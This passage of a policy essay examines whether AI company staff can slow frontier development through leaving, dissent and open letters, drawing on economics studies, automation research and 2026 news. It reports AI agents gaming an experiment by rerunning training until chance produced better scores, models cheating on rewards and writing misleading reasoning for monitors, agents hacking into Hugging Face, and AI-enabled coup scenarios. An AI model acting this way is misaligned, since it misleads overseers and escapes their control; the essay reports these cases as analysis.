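The exponent of 0.3 is uncertain because it is unclear how well computing power can make up for missing researchers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, a company can replace one input with the other fairly easily, but if it is near zero, the company needs both in fixed proportions, so the scarcer one limits its progress.

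Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and researchers from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their simpler model, the elasticity was well above 1, which means computing power could replace researchers. Their other model accounted for useful experiments becoming larger as frontier AI models grow, and there the elasticity was about zero, which means computing power could not replace them. The data cover too few companies and years to show which model is right.

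For a moderate loss of staff, the disagreement matters less than it seems to. A standard formula for research speed is

speed = (0.3 × L^ρ + 0.7 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ,

where L and C are staff and computing power as fractions of their normal levels and σ is the elasticity. (At σ = 1 the formula turns into the power law of the example.) With 613 researchers instead of 834 and unchanged computing power, the company is 8% slower if σ is 2.5, 9% slower if it is 1, and 10% slower if it is 0.5.

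The result changes greatly only when σ is close to zero. In that case, the company slows by about 27%, in proportion to the people it has lost, if researchers are the scarce input, but it can lose a quarter of its researchers and hardly slow if chips are. Chips for experiments are in short supply, so they are probably often the limit, but a company that loses the people who choose the experiments may waste the chips it has.

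*Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger 2016) compares German and Austrian university departments that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing. In the short run, losing 10% of the scientists reduced output about four times as much as losing 10% of the facilities. The damage from the dismissals also lasted, while the bombed departments recovered. The comparison with AI companies is rough, because a chemistry department of the 1930s relied much less on expensive equipment than a frontier AI company does on chips.

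Researchers may not stay this scarce. One reader of the essay on employee incentives argued that AI talent is rare because at most a few thousand people have ever been able to experiment on large clusters of chips. Tens of thousands more could learn if companies gave them access, and automated research could reduce the need for people.

### What researchers take with them

The number of researchers who leave does not measure what they know. In the example, a 2% gain in speed gives the rival about one extra week of work a year. If one recruit brought a training method that the rival would have needed a month to discover, that method would save the rival about four times as much time in the first year as the labour of all 221 recruits. The pessimistic argument therefore depends heavily on how much knowledge researchers take with them.

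Studies of inventors show that a good deal of knowledge moves with them when they change employers. *Recruiting for Ideas* (Singh and Agrawal, 2011) compared how often companies cited an inventor's earlier patents before and after hiring that inventor, using similar patents as a control. Citations by the new employer rose by about 219% on average. But almost half of the increase came from the recruits building on their own earlier work, and their share of it stayed high over time. Much of the knowledge seems to have stayed with the recruits, so a rival would need to keep the people it hired to go on benefiting.

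Moving can also make people less productive. Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It with Them?*, followed star investment-bank analysts who changed employers. The analysts' performance fell immediately and stayed lower for at least five years. The fall was largest for those who moved alone or to a weaker firm, while those who moved with colleagues or to a stronger firm showed no significant drop. If AI researchers are similar, a rival would gain much more from hiring a whole team than from hiring the same number of people one at a time.

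Departures may also make the colleagues who stay less productive. *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) examined what happened to inventors after a co-inventor died early. Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors were producing 15% fewer patents, weighted by citations, than they otherwise would have. The example above ignores this effect, so it may understate the damage to the company that pauses.

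None of these studies covers frontier AI, and patents are a poor guide to an industry that keeps its best methods secret. A recruit who knows an unpublished method may be worth more than an inventor whose patents anyone can read. But AI methods go out of date quickly. Researchers who leave in the first month of a pause know roughly what the frontier looks like, while the knowledge of those who leave after a year is a year old, unless their employer has kept up its research. A company would lose more people in a long pause, but each would have less to tell a rival.

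### Who might stay or leave the field

Caution can also attract researchers, as Amodei says it has at Anthropic. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) describes Jacob Coxon, the kind of researcher a paused company would fear losing. He had spent three years pretraining models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined in 2026 because he considered it more cautious. In September he left Anthropic and the industry, saying that neither company was acting responsibly.

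Coxon is one person, and people who resign in public over the danger of AI are hardly typical of their colleagues. But his case points to a gap in the argument, because companies that don't slow down lose researchers too. If a third of the normal departures in the example, 0.5% of staff a month, were people who thought the company was moving too fast, and a pause persuaded them to stay, the monthly rate during the pause would be 3.5%. The company would then lose about 182 extra people over the year instead of 221.

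Withdrawing a promise to pause could also drive some staff away. A reader of Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic employees had insisted more than a dozen times that the company's old policy was binding. Some of those employees may have joined partly because they believed that.

Some of the people who left might quit AI, as Coxon did. If only half of the 221 joined the rival, the rival would speed up by about 1%, but the company that paused would still be 9% slower. That would reassure someone who wants the whole field to slow down, but not an executive worried about falling behind.

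A company could also try to give its capability researchers a reason to stay. The essay on employee incentives recommends warning staff early, perhaps with an internal betting market on the chance of a pause, and keeping a current plan for everyone's new role. Unhappy researchers could take paid leave, for several years if necessary. One reader objected that a company losing its lead could hardly afford to spend billions on people who weren't improving its models.

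The essay's author later suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a safety project to join if normal work stopped, but doubted that a large company could switch over within days or weeks. Another reader thought the switch would be easier, because software companies reorganise all the time and the people who run servers or clean data could carry on much as before. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale during its pretraining delay, moving more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to alignment and related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

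Pay is harder to get right. A pause could reduce the value of staff shares, so one reader proposed paying researchers mainly in cash, and another suggested that companies buy back shares already granted. Either change would reduce staff's losses from a pause, but it would also weaken their reason to stay. A cash bonus for those who remain until the pause ends would avoid both problems, though a rival could offer to match it.

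## The view that staff have little power, and less as research is automated

Sceptics can accept that good researchers are scarce but doubt they have much influence over how fast a company goes. Managers can live with dissent, and the people most worried about AI can become a smaller minority each year as a company grows. AI agents are also taking over much of the work that made researchers hard to replace. If sceptics are right, executives have little to fear from a staff revolt over speed, and not much more from losing researchers to a rival during a pause.

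### Agreeing with the critics

Managers can deal with critics most easily by agreeing with them. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company published an account of its AI-driven research gains at the same time. Some executives had also signed the July letter. When managers say they want a slowdown too, an employee who argues for one may struggle to show that those managers have refused anything.

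Managers can also turn a demand on the company into a request to governments or competitors. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. The company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The essay said that a pause by one company is "achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less". Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause while preparing to go public. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to publicly track how close they are to recursive self-improvement.

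This answer may be sincere, and it may be correct if a unilateral slowdown only changes which company leads. But it leaves employees with little leverage. They can't make a competitor or the Chinese government agree to slow down, so their managers can support a slowdown indefinitely without having to start one.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a similar complaint about Amodei's September proposals, which Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both welcomed. Karpf has analysed technology executives' manifestos for years, and he thinks Amodei believes what he writes. But he also thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale, and would revise any proposal that hindered Anthropic. Karpf was writing about self-regulation and did not discuss staff pressure, but his argument matters for staff because an executive who has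 publicly adopted their cause can choose the version of it that interferes least with the company's business.

A rich company can hire its critics as well as replace them. Karpf keeps seeing Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He expects that outside evaluators who worked beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of their pay would eventually apply for jobs there. Anyone else able to criticise the company in detail might do the same.

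Companies also give up less in some concessions than they appear to. In August, OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its Astra model, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in the following week. Other models' share of the chips rose, which made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI imposed these restrictions for security reasons, not to satisfy its staff. But if staff had won a halt to work on one model, managers could have moved the chips in the same way and lost little.

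Anthropic's decision in November to delay pretraining is harder for the sceptic to explain. Less than six months after saying that a unilateral pause would achieve much less, the company began a small one. It isn't clear that staff influenced the decision. But when executives say publicly that AI is moving too fast, their employees can hold them to it, and doing nothing becomes a little more embarrassing.

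### How growth changes a company's staff

Most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, according to Nolan. Many also came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to do the most good possible and came to see AI as one of humanity's most neglected risks. The company now has more than 5,000 employees. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew.

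A company's growth can weaken the staff who support a slowdown, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 120 of a company's 200 staff would support one. If the company hires another 4,800 people and one in ten of them would also support it, the number of supporters rises to 600, but their share of the staff falls from 60% to 12%. A walkout by the supporters would have crippled the original company, but the larger one might be able to work around it.

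Staff influence also depends on position, not just on share of the workforce. If the original 120 still run pretraining, they could delay the next model as effectively as before, even if the company has hired many salespeople. Early employees have often risen to senior positions, and Anthropic's co-founders kept majority control of the shareholder vote. So growth may have weakened the safety-minded staff without weakening their most powerful colleagues. In that case, the company's pace depends more on what a few leaders believe and less on what they can persuade everyone else to accept.

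Nolan has few sources, and former employees who talk to a reporter are likely to be more disappointed than most. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company remains true to its vision of building AI that puts safety and humans at the centre. But the change may continue, because some prominent people in AI safety broke with Anthropic before its listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to "get everyone killed". If such people stop applying, Anthropic will have to hire others, who may worry less.

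### Staff as a check on their leaders

The broadest argument about automation and staff power comes from work on coups. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that nobody has ever been able to seize a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom might refuse an order or warn others, and leaders who expect refusals may never try. AI systems that could do the same work and were loyal only to the leader would remove this obstacle, so a very small group, or even one person, could take power. The paper also warns about AI systems with secret loyalties and about a few insiders having sole access to the most powerful capabilities.

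The first part of this argument applies fairly well to AI companies. A chief executive who needs a thousand researchers has to consider what they will put up with. One who needs fifty has fewer people to satisfy, and one who needs none could ignore the staff.

But staff are a much weaker check on fast development than on a coup. Almost everyone at an AI company would presumably refuse to help overthrow a government, but most capability researchers took their jobs to build more powerful models, so automating their work would remove little resistance to fast development. Leaks could ruin a coup but are less of a threat to fast development, because companies already publish blog posts about their plans to automate research.

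Staff can also prevent a slowdown, which has no real parallel in a coup. If automation freed executives from depending on researchers, they could speed up or slow down against the researchers' wishes. Most would probably speed up because commercial pressure is so strong, but a leader who wanted to stop would have one fewer obstacle.

### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. In the second quarter the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic acknowledged that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated that AI had increased their output about fourfold, though the company thought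 the true figure was somewhat lower.

OpenAI's researchers have made the same change. Until June, the agents in its research organisation worked fewer total hours than the people. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* noted that this number measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The total includes time agents spend on failed experiments.

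Controlled comparisons are better evidence, but they cover narrow tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot did not measure how fast people were without AI.

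AI agents already do better than people on some well-defined problems. In one Anthropic experiment, two researchers spent a week studying how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

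In July, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a brief prompt. The Decoder's article *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reported that Sol chose the training settings and chips and ran the training script. An OpenAI employee later qualified the claim.

### What agents still do badly

All this would matter less to staff if agents could easily take over the remaining work too. Two studies tested this by giving agents whole research projects.

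*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI had AI agents try to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither of the two main models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, had seen this method. Epoch gave each of them 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

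On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training slower, and when Epoch compared the methods over similar amounts of time, the figure dropped to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their recorded reasoning showed that they knew this was misleading. A company relying on such agents would need people to check everything the agents submitted, which would use up some of the time they saved.

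Epoch then tested models whose training data probably included the human method. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the method from memory, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method and stopped after several bad results. Agents evidently have trouble both finding good ideas and making them work.

In the second study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and chips for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

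The agents did all the engineering without help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They proposed research directions close to those of the human authors, then abandoned them based on results from small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours. They finished with time left and more than half of their budget for model calls unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats and continued in the same direction.

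Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew they were reading an AI's work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all of the same failures.

OpenAI's own records also suggest that research still depends on people. High-level planning makes up a minimal part of what its coding agents produce. Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of those that agents completed successfully in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention. The *Technical primer* published on November 30 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, also states that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

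### How long that might last

Newer models have since overtaken those tested in both experiments. Owen and Bye themselves described progress as exceptionally fast. Epoch staff also gave models a range of the organisation's regular tasks, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored 65% on average. In an earlier, smaller trial by a colleague, AI had failed every task.

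Anthropic has tried to measure judgement directly. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had made a bad choice, and asked various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the best model did so 64% of the time. Using only bad choices favoured the models. In a separate set of moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

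The company also argues that AI may not need great judgement to take over most of the work, because progress between rare breakthroughs comes largely from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and agents are good at that. *AI as Normal Technology*, a newsletter by two of the Kirgis study's authors, disputes this in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The two authors expect agents to speed up narrow improvements such as efficiency, but not to bring about explosive progress that way.

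If the companies' own forecasts are right, staff have little time to use their influence before research is automated. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Both companies have reasons to impress investors, which may influence their forecasts. Google's published assessment of Gemini 4 Argon found that the model had not reached the company's thresholds for automated AI research. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives a roughly 30% chance that Google will report crossing one of them by late 2027.

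### Why automation cuts both ways

If agents can do the work of people who refuse, they can also do the work of people who leave. In the invented company of 1,000 researchers, research speed was proportional to the number of researchers to the power 0.3. The extra departures during a year-long pause therefore made research 9% slower afterwards, and a refusal to work by a third of the staff would slow it by about 11% for as long as it lasted. If automation lowered the exponent to 0.1, these slowdowns would shrink to 3% and 4%.

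An executive therefore can't consistently argue both that staff are too replaceable to influence the company and that they are too valuable to risk losing in a pause. Someone who believes staff have little power should worry less about them leaving, and so has one less reason to reject a unilateral slowdown, though the fear of losing the lead would remain.

At least until agents can find new methods themselves, automation might weaken a strike more than it weakens talent flight, because people who leave take knowledge with them as well as labour. In the Epoch experiment, agents could not rediscover a method that people had found, and could not fully match it even when they had the paper describing it. A rival would therefore still gain from hiring someone from a paused company who knew how to make an unpublished method work. It could gain more than it would have before automation, since its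 agents could quickly write the code and run the experiments that the new employee asked for.

### The people who remain

For a time, automation could make some researchers more important. Under Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science, speeding up one part of a process helps only as much as the remaining parts allow. If half of a project needs people, making the other half a hundred times faster makes the whole project only about twice as fast. The people doing the slow half then largely determine the company's pace.

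A project might take ten days of a researcher's time, nine for coding and experiments and one for deciding what to try and whether to trust the result. If agents take over the nine days, she can direct ten projects in the time she used to spend on one. If she then refuses to work, all ten lose their director.

If automation makes each researcher ten times as productive, a company could do its old amount of research with a tenth of its researchers, so many of a researcher's colleagues might be able to replace her. Whether she gains power depends on how much better her judgement is than theirs, and on whether the company has enough chips to run ten times as many projects. Because chips are in short supply, most companies would probably have more researchers than they need, though the few who reliably choose the right experiments would become more valuable.

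People who check the agents' work are in a less secure position. Anthropic says that human review of code has become a bottleneck, so reviewers can slow everything down, but only as long as the company insists on human review. An automated reviewer already reads every proposed change at Anthropic, and a company in a hurry could decide that this was enough. It would still need good ideas, so automation may preserve the influence of capability researchers for longer than that of safety staff, who are more likely to want a slowdown.

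A small group of experts would agree on a joint demand more easily than a thousand researchers would. But AI agents may be reducing the contact through which employees learn what their colleagues think. At OpenAI, several teams that held sessions to help researchers with failing experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them. An Anthropic employee said people now ask Claude for the small favours they used to ask of each other, and called each missed request "a lost bid for human collaboration". Nobody has studied whether this makes staff less likely to protest together, but people who rarely talk will find it harder to learn how many others would join them.

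Managers would also have more control over a small group. They could afford to pay each person far more if they employed fifty people instead of a thousand, and they could choose which fifty to keep. A company that wanted to move fast would have strong reason to keep researchers who wanted the same thing.

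## Whether open letters and internal dissent have changed decisions

AI company staff published two well-known open letters about the dangers of their own work, in June 2024 and July 2026. In the months around the second letter, staff also argued inside the companies about how fast to go, and several companies slowed parts of their training. The overlap in timing is fairly easy to show, but it is much harder to show that staff caused the slowdowns.

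### The right to warn

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, one of whom had also worked at Anthropic. Six, all from OpenAI, signed anonymously. Five of the thirteen described themselves as current employees, and four of those withheld their names.

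They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have little obligation to share it. Employees could tell the public, but broad confidentiality agreements stopped them. Whistleblower law was little help, because it mostly protects people who report illegal acts, and no law yet covered many of the risks that worried them. They asked companies to accept four principles:

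1. The company will not use contracts to forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding pay that staff have already earned.
2. It will give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

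The signatories wanted these principles to give them the freedom to raise concerns. None of the principles would delay a training run, and a slowdown could follow only if someone with authority acted on those concerns.

Companies changed some practices, but some of the changes came before the letter. In May 2024 OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce contract terms that barred them from criticising it. A week before the letter, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, it also announced a new Safety and Security Committee and said it had begun training its next frontier model. In October 2024 OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic promised in the second version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that non-disparagement terms would not keep staff from voicing safety concerns. These later steps partly meet the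 letter's first two principles. But US senators had been pressing OpenAI about its contracts since the summer, so the letter was at most one cause among several.

The fourth principle requires much more of a company, and OpenAI's recent conduct suggests it is far from accepting it. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, saying they had broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) interpreted the firings as a signal that the company would tolerate only limited dissent.

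Platformer's sceptical 2024 account, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, described how technology companies usually absorb such protests. Idealistic employees meet obstacles and speak out. The company then breaks up their team and announces that the team's work is now everyone's responsibility. Platformer's examples came from Meta and Google, but OpenAI had just lost both leaders of its "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people.

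### What the July 2026 letter asked for

The second letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on July 28, 2026, and had far more support. Its signatories asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They warned that once AI systems do most AI research, capabilities could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that the world might then need a way to gain time.

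The signatories did not ask their own employers to slow down. They wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier together. The headline of ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) went further than the signatories had. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, more accurately reported that the signatories were not asking anyone to pause at that time. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

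The letter had 1,134 signatures by the evening of July 28, and the count on its website soon reached 1,171. It was 1,224 when Mowshowitz wrote about the letter the next day in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. By early August, the programmer Simon Willison was quoting 1,324.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day as *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. It included 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz thought the most conspicuous absence was Elon Musk's xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

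Andrew Trask, a reader of the letter, estimated the share of staff who signed it by dividing the number of signatures from each company by the number of people who listed that company as their employer on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI, and 1.9% for Google and DeepMind, or about 4% overall. LinkedIn counts are imprecise, and the site listed 5,567 people at Anthropic two months before the company reported about 5,300, but only very large errors would change the order of the companies.

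The 4% of staff who signed would probably be harder for a company to lose than a random 4%, because the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people. The list also includes some of the capability researchers whom a slowdown would affect most. At least five OpenAI signatories gave job titles in pretraining. Another OpenAI employee, Geoff Penington, wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, and that he now partly wished they were harder.

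This is weak evidence against the idea that capability researchers would all leave a company that slowed down. The signatories supported a way for everyone to slow down together, and someone can sincerely want that and still leave an employer that slows down alone.

### When the chief executive signs

The July letter is a poor example of staff pressure, which normally means employees wanting something their managers don't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed it, as did several of his co-founders. Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta respectively, and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both officially endorsed the letter.

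The more than 500 Anthropic employees who signed were publicly agreeing with their chief executive, and some may have signed partly for that reason. An employee takes little risk by signing a letter that the chief executive has also signed, and may even gain from it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a similar worry about job candidates, who may praise Anthropic's safety practices because they think the company wants to hear it.

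Signing had evidently become safer by 2026, perhaps because the request was milder and the signers' bosses agreed with it. Six of the 13 signatories in 2024 (46%) withheld their names, compared with 267 of 1,134 (24%) on the first day of the 2026 letter, even though the people signing in 2026 were current employees with jobs to lose. The 267 who stayed anonymous must have thought that some risk remained.

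The letter could have put more pressure on managers at Google and Meta, but only a small share of Google's staff had signed it, and they were asking for something only a government could provide. ABC7 reported that Meta declined to comment on the letter and Google did not immediately respond.

The distinction between staff and managers is also unclear at the top. Pachocki is an executive and one of the researchers OpenAI would find hardest to replace. The former DeepMind scientist who thought that ten star researchers could sway a company was imagining people of roughly this rank. When Pachocki argues for going slower, outsiders can't tell whether he is expressing management's view or changing it.

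The letter may have had a less visible effect on the signatories themselves. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In Granovetter's terms, employees who had been waiting for others to act could now see that more than a thousand colleagues shared at least some of their concern. That could make later action easier, even if the letter changed no decision.

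But the signatories agreed on less than the total suggests. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world must coordinate to slow down if it is to survive. His colleague Micah Carroll wanted the option of an indefinite ban on AI development. Another OpenAI signatory, Vie McCoy, opposed stopping and promised to fight a permanent pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary but thought that having no plan for one would be negligent. An executive would have trouble finding a step beyond endorsing the letter that satisfied all four.

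### Critics of the letter

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, thought the signatories had understated the danger. They opened by saying that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this was not guaranteed. Soares compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and start their joint statement by praising the shorter commutes. He also objected to the request for time to "develop security measures", because he thought such measures would be useless against machines that can improve themselves and that the phrase made the problem sound more manageable than it is.

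Mowshowitz agreed with some of this but thought Soares was too harsh. He argued that the letter was vague on purpose, so that people could sign it without sharing one view of the risks or believing it was already time to slow down. A stronger letter would have lost signatures, probably from the most senior people first. Both men may be right, since the vagueness helped the organisers show broad agreement but also made the letter easy for companies to endorse without changing anything.

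Other critics doubted the companies' motives. The New York politician Alex Bores complained in September about technology firms that announce one thing and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. His complaint was about the companies rather than the employees who signed, but it suggests that a company's official endorsement may commit it to little.

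The US government was not obviously receptive to the signatories' appeal. In early September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because, he said, "the Chinese won't pause". The signatories had tried to anticipate this objection by asking for an international effort.

### Disputes inside the companies

Disagreement became more public in September. On September 6 Pachocki published an essay saying that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Axios described an "existential debate" inside OpenAI over how far and how fast to go. Two days later, Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, publicly agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for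 aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

Senior employees rarely support a departing critic of their company in public, and Curi reported that several of Coxon's other colleagues also supported him publicly. They endorsed his concerns but did not publicly refuse any work or threaten to leave too.

By November some staff wanted more than a slower pace. Mills (2026) reported in *AI employees sound alarm* on November 24 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Her article drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who told her that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Models that learn from rewards were getting better at cheating to earn them, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote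 a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

Some of the people she spoke to thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. A middle option was to keep future frontier models inside the company and perhaps offer outsiders limited access through products for business, science and mathematics.

Keeping models internal, like delaying a release, would barely slow development. Researchers might even have more chips if fewer customers needed them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases.

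Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, so the dispute is very unlikely to be invented. But they are a tiny fraction of the roughly 16,000 people LinkedIn showed at the two companies, and not all of the sources worked there. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. The article is therefore good evidence that staff were seriously discussing whether to stop training, but not of how many wanted to stop. Several feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which suggests they did not feel they were winning the argument.

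### The order of events

If staff pressure caused the slowdowns, it must have come before them. The main public events of 2026 happened in this order:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its agents hacked into Hugging Face |
| By July 28 | Altman says the breach forced a pause in training |
| July 28 | Staff publish the *Pacing the Frontier* letter |
| Mid-August | Anthropic insists that it doesn't need to slow down |
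| August 18 | OpenAI announces a pause in some model work |
| September 2 | Fortune reports that Anthropic has paused some training |
| September 6–8 | Pachocki publishes his essay, and Coxon resigns |
| September 12 | The four biggest companies endorse slower development |
| November 19 | Anthropic lists on the stock market |
| November 24 | Axios reports staff doubts about unreleased models |
| November 30 | Amodei announces the delay to pretraining |

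The letter can't have caused the first of these pauses. Axios reported that Altman blamed the pause on the Hugging Face breach, and that he later said on a podcast that the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development". The podcast came out on July 28, the same day as the letter. Employees may have been complaining internally before then, and the letter was circulating before its publication. But the breach gave OpenAI an obvious reason to stop some of its work, whatever its staff thought. The company had already deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model involved and cut off its own researchers' access to it.

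OpenAI's August announcement came three weeks after the letter. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) tied the pause to Astra's potentially critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's safety policy, as Nolan reported in July, already promised to pause development at the "critical" level until the company had better controls, so a written rule pointed towards a pause before anyone signed the letter. Safety staff could still have influenced the decision by running the tests that trigger such rules, but that would have been part of their job rather than a protest.

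Anthropic's pause is even harder to credit to the letter. Its employees had signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, yet OpenAI paused first. Anthropic was still insisting in August that its safety measures were solid enough, and it paused some of its training only around the start of September. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) connected that decision to the hacks. The pauses seem to have followed evidence of danger more closely than signatures. A comparison of two companies is suggestive at best, and Anthropic's staff may have signed so readily because they already trusted their managers.

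The public calls on September 12 for slower development came less than a week after Pachocki's essay and Coxon's resignation. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described how the four biggest companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another. Rivals' statements probably influenced each company, since endorsing a slowdown is much safer when competitors do the same. Staff could have influenced the timing, but Altman had been talking about pacing AI since July, and Amodei had signed the letter himself. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) described the agreement as harder to put into practice than to announce.

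The November reporting on staff doubts does not explain Anthropic's delay to pretraining either. Amodei announced the delay six days after Mills's article, but the spokesperson who replied to her for that article had already mentioned delays to the pretraining of a recent model. The internal arguments Mills described might still have contributed.

### Why the breach makes staff influence hard to detect

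The breach could have caused both the staff letter and the pauses. An event that alarms a thousand employees will usually alarm their managers too. The letter and the pauses would then come close together in time even if neither affected the other.

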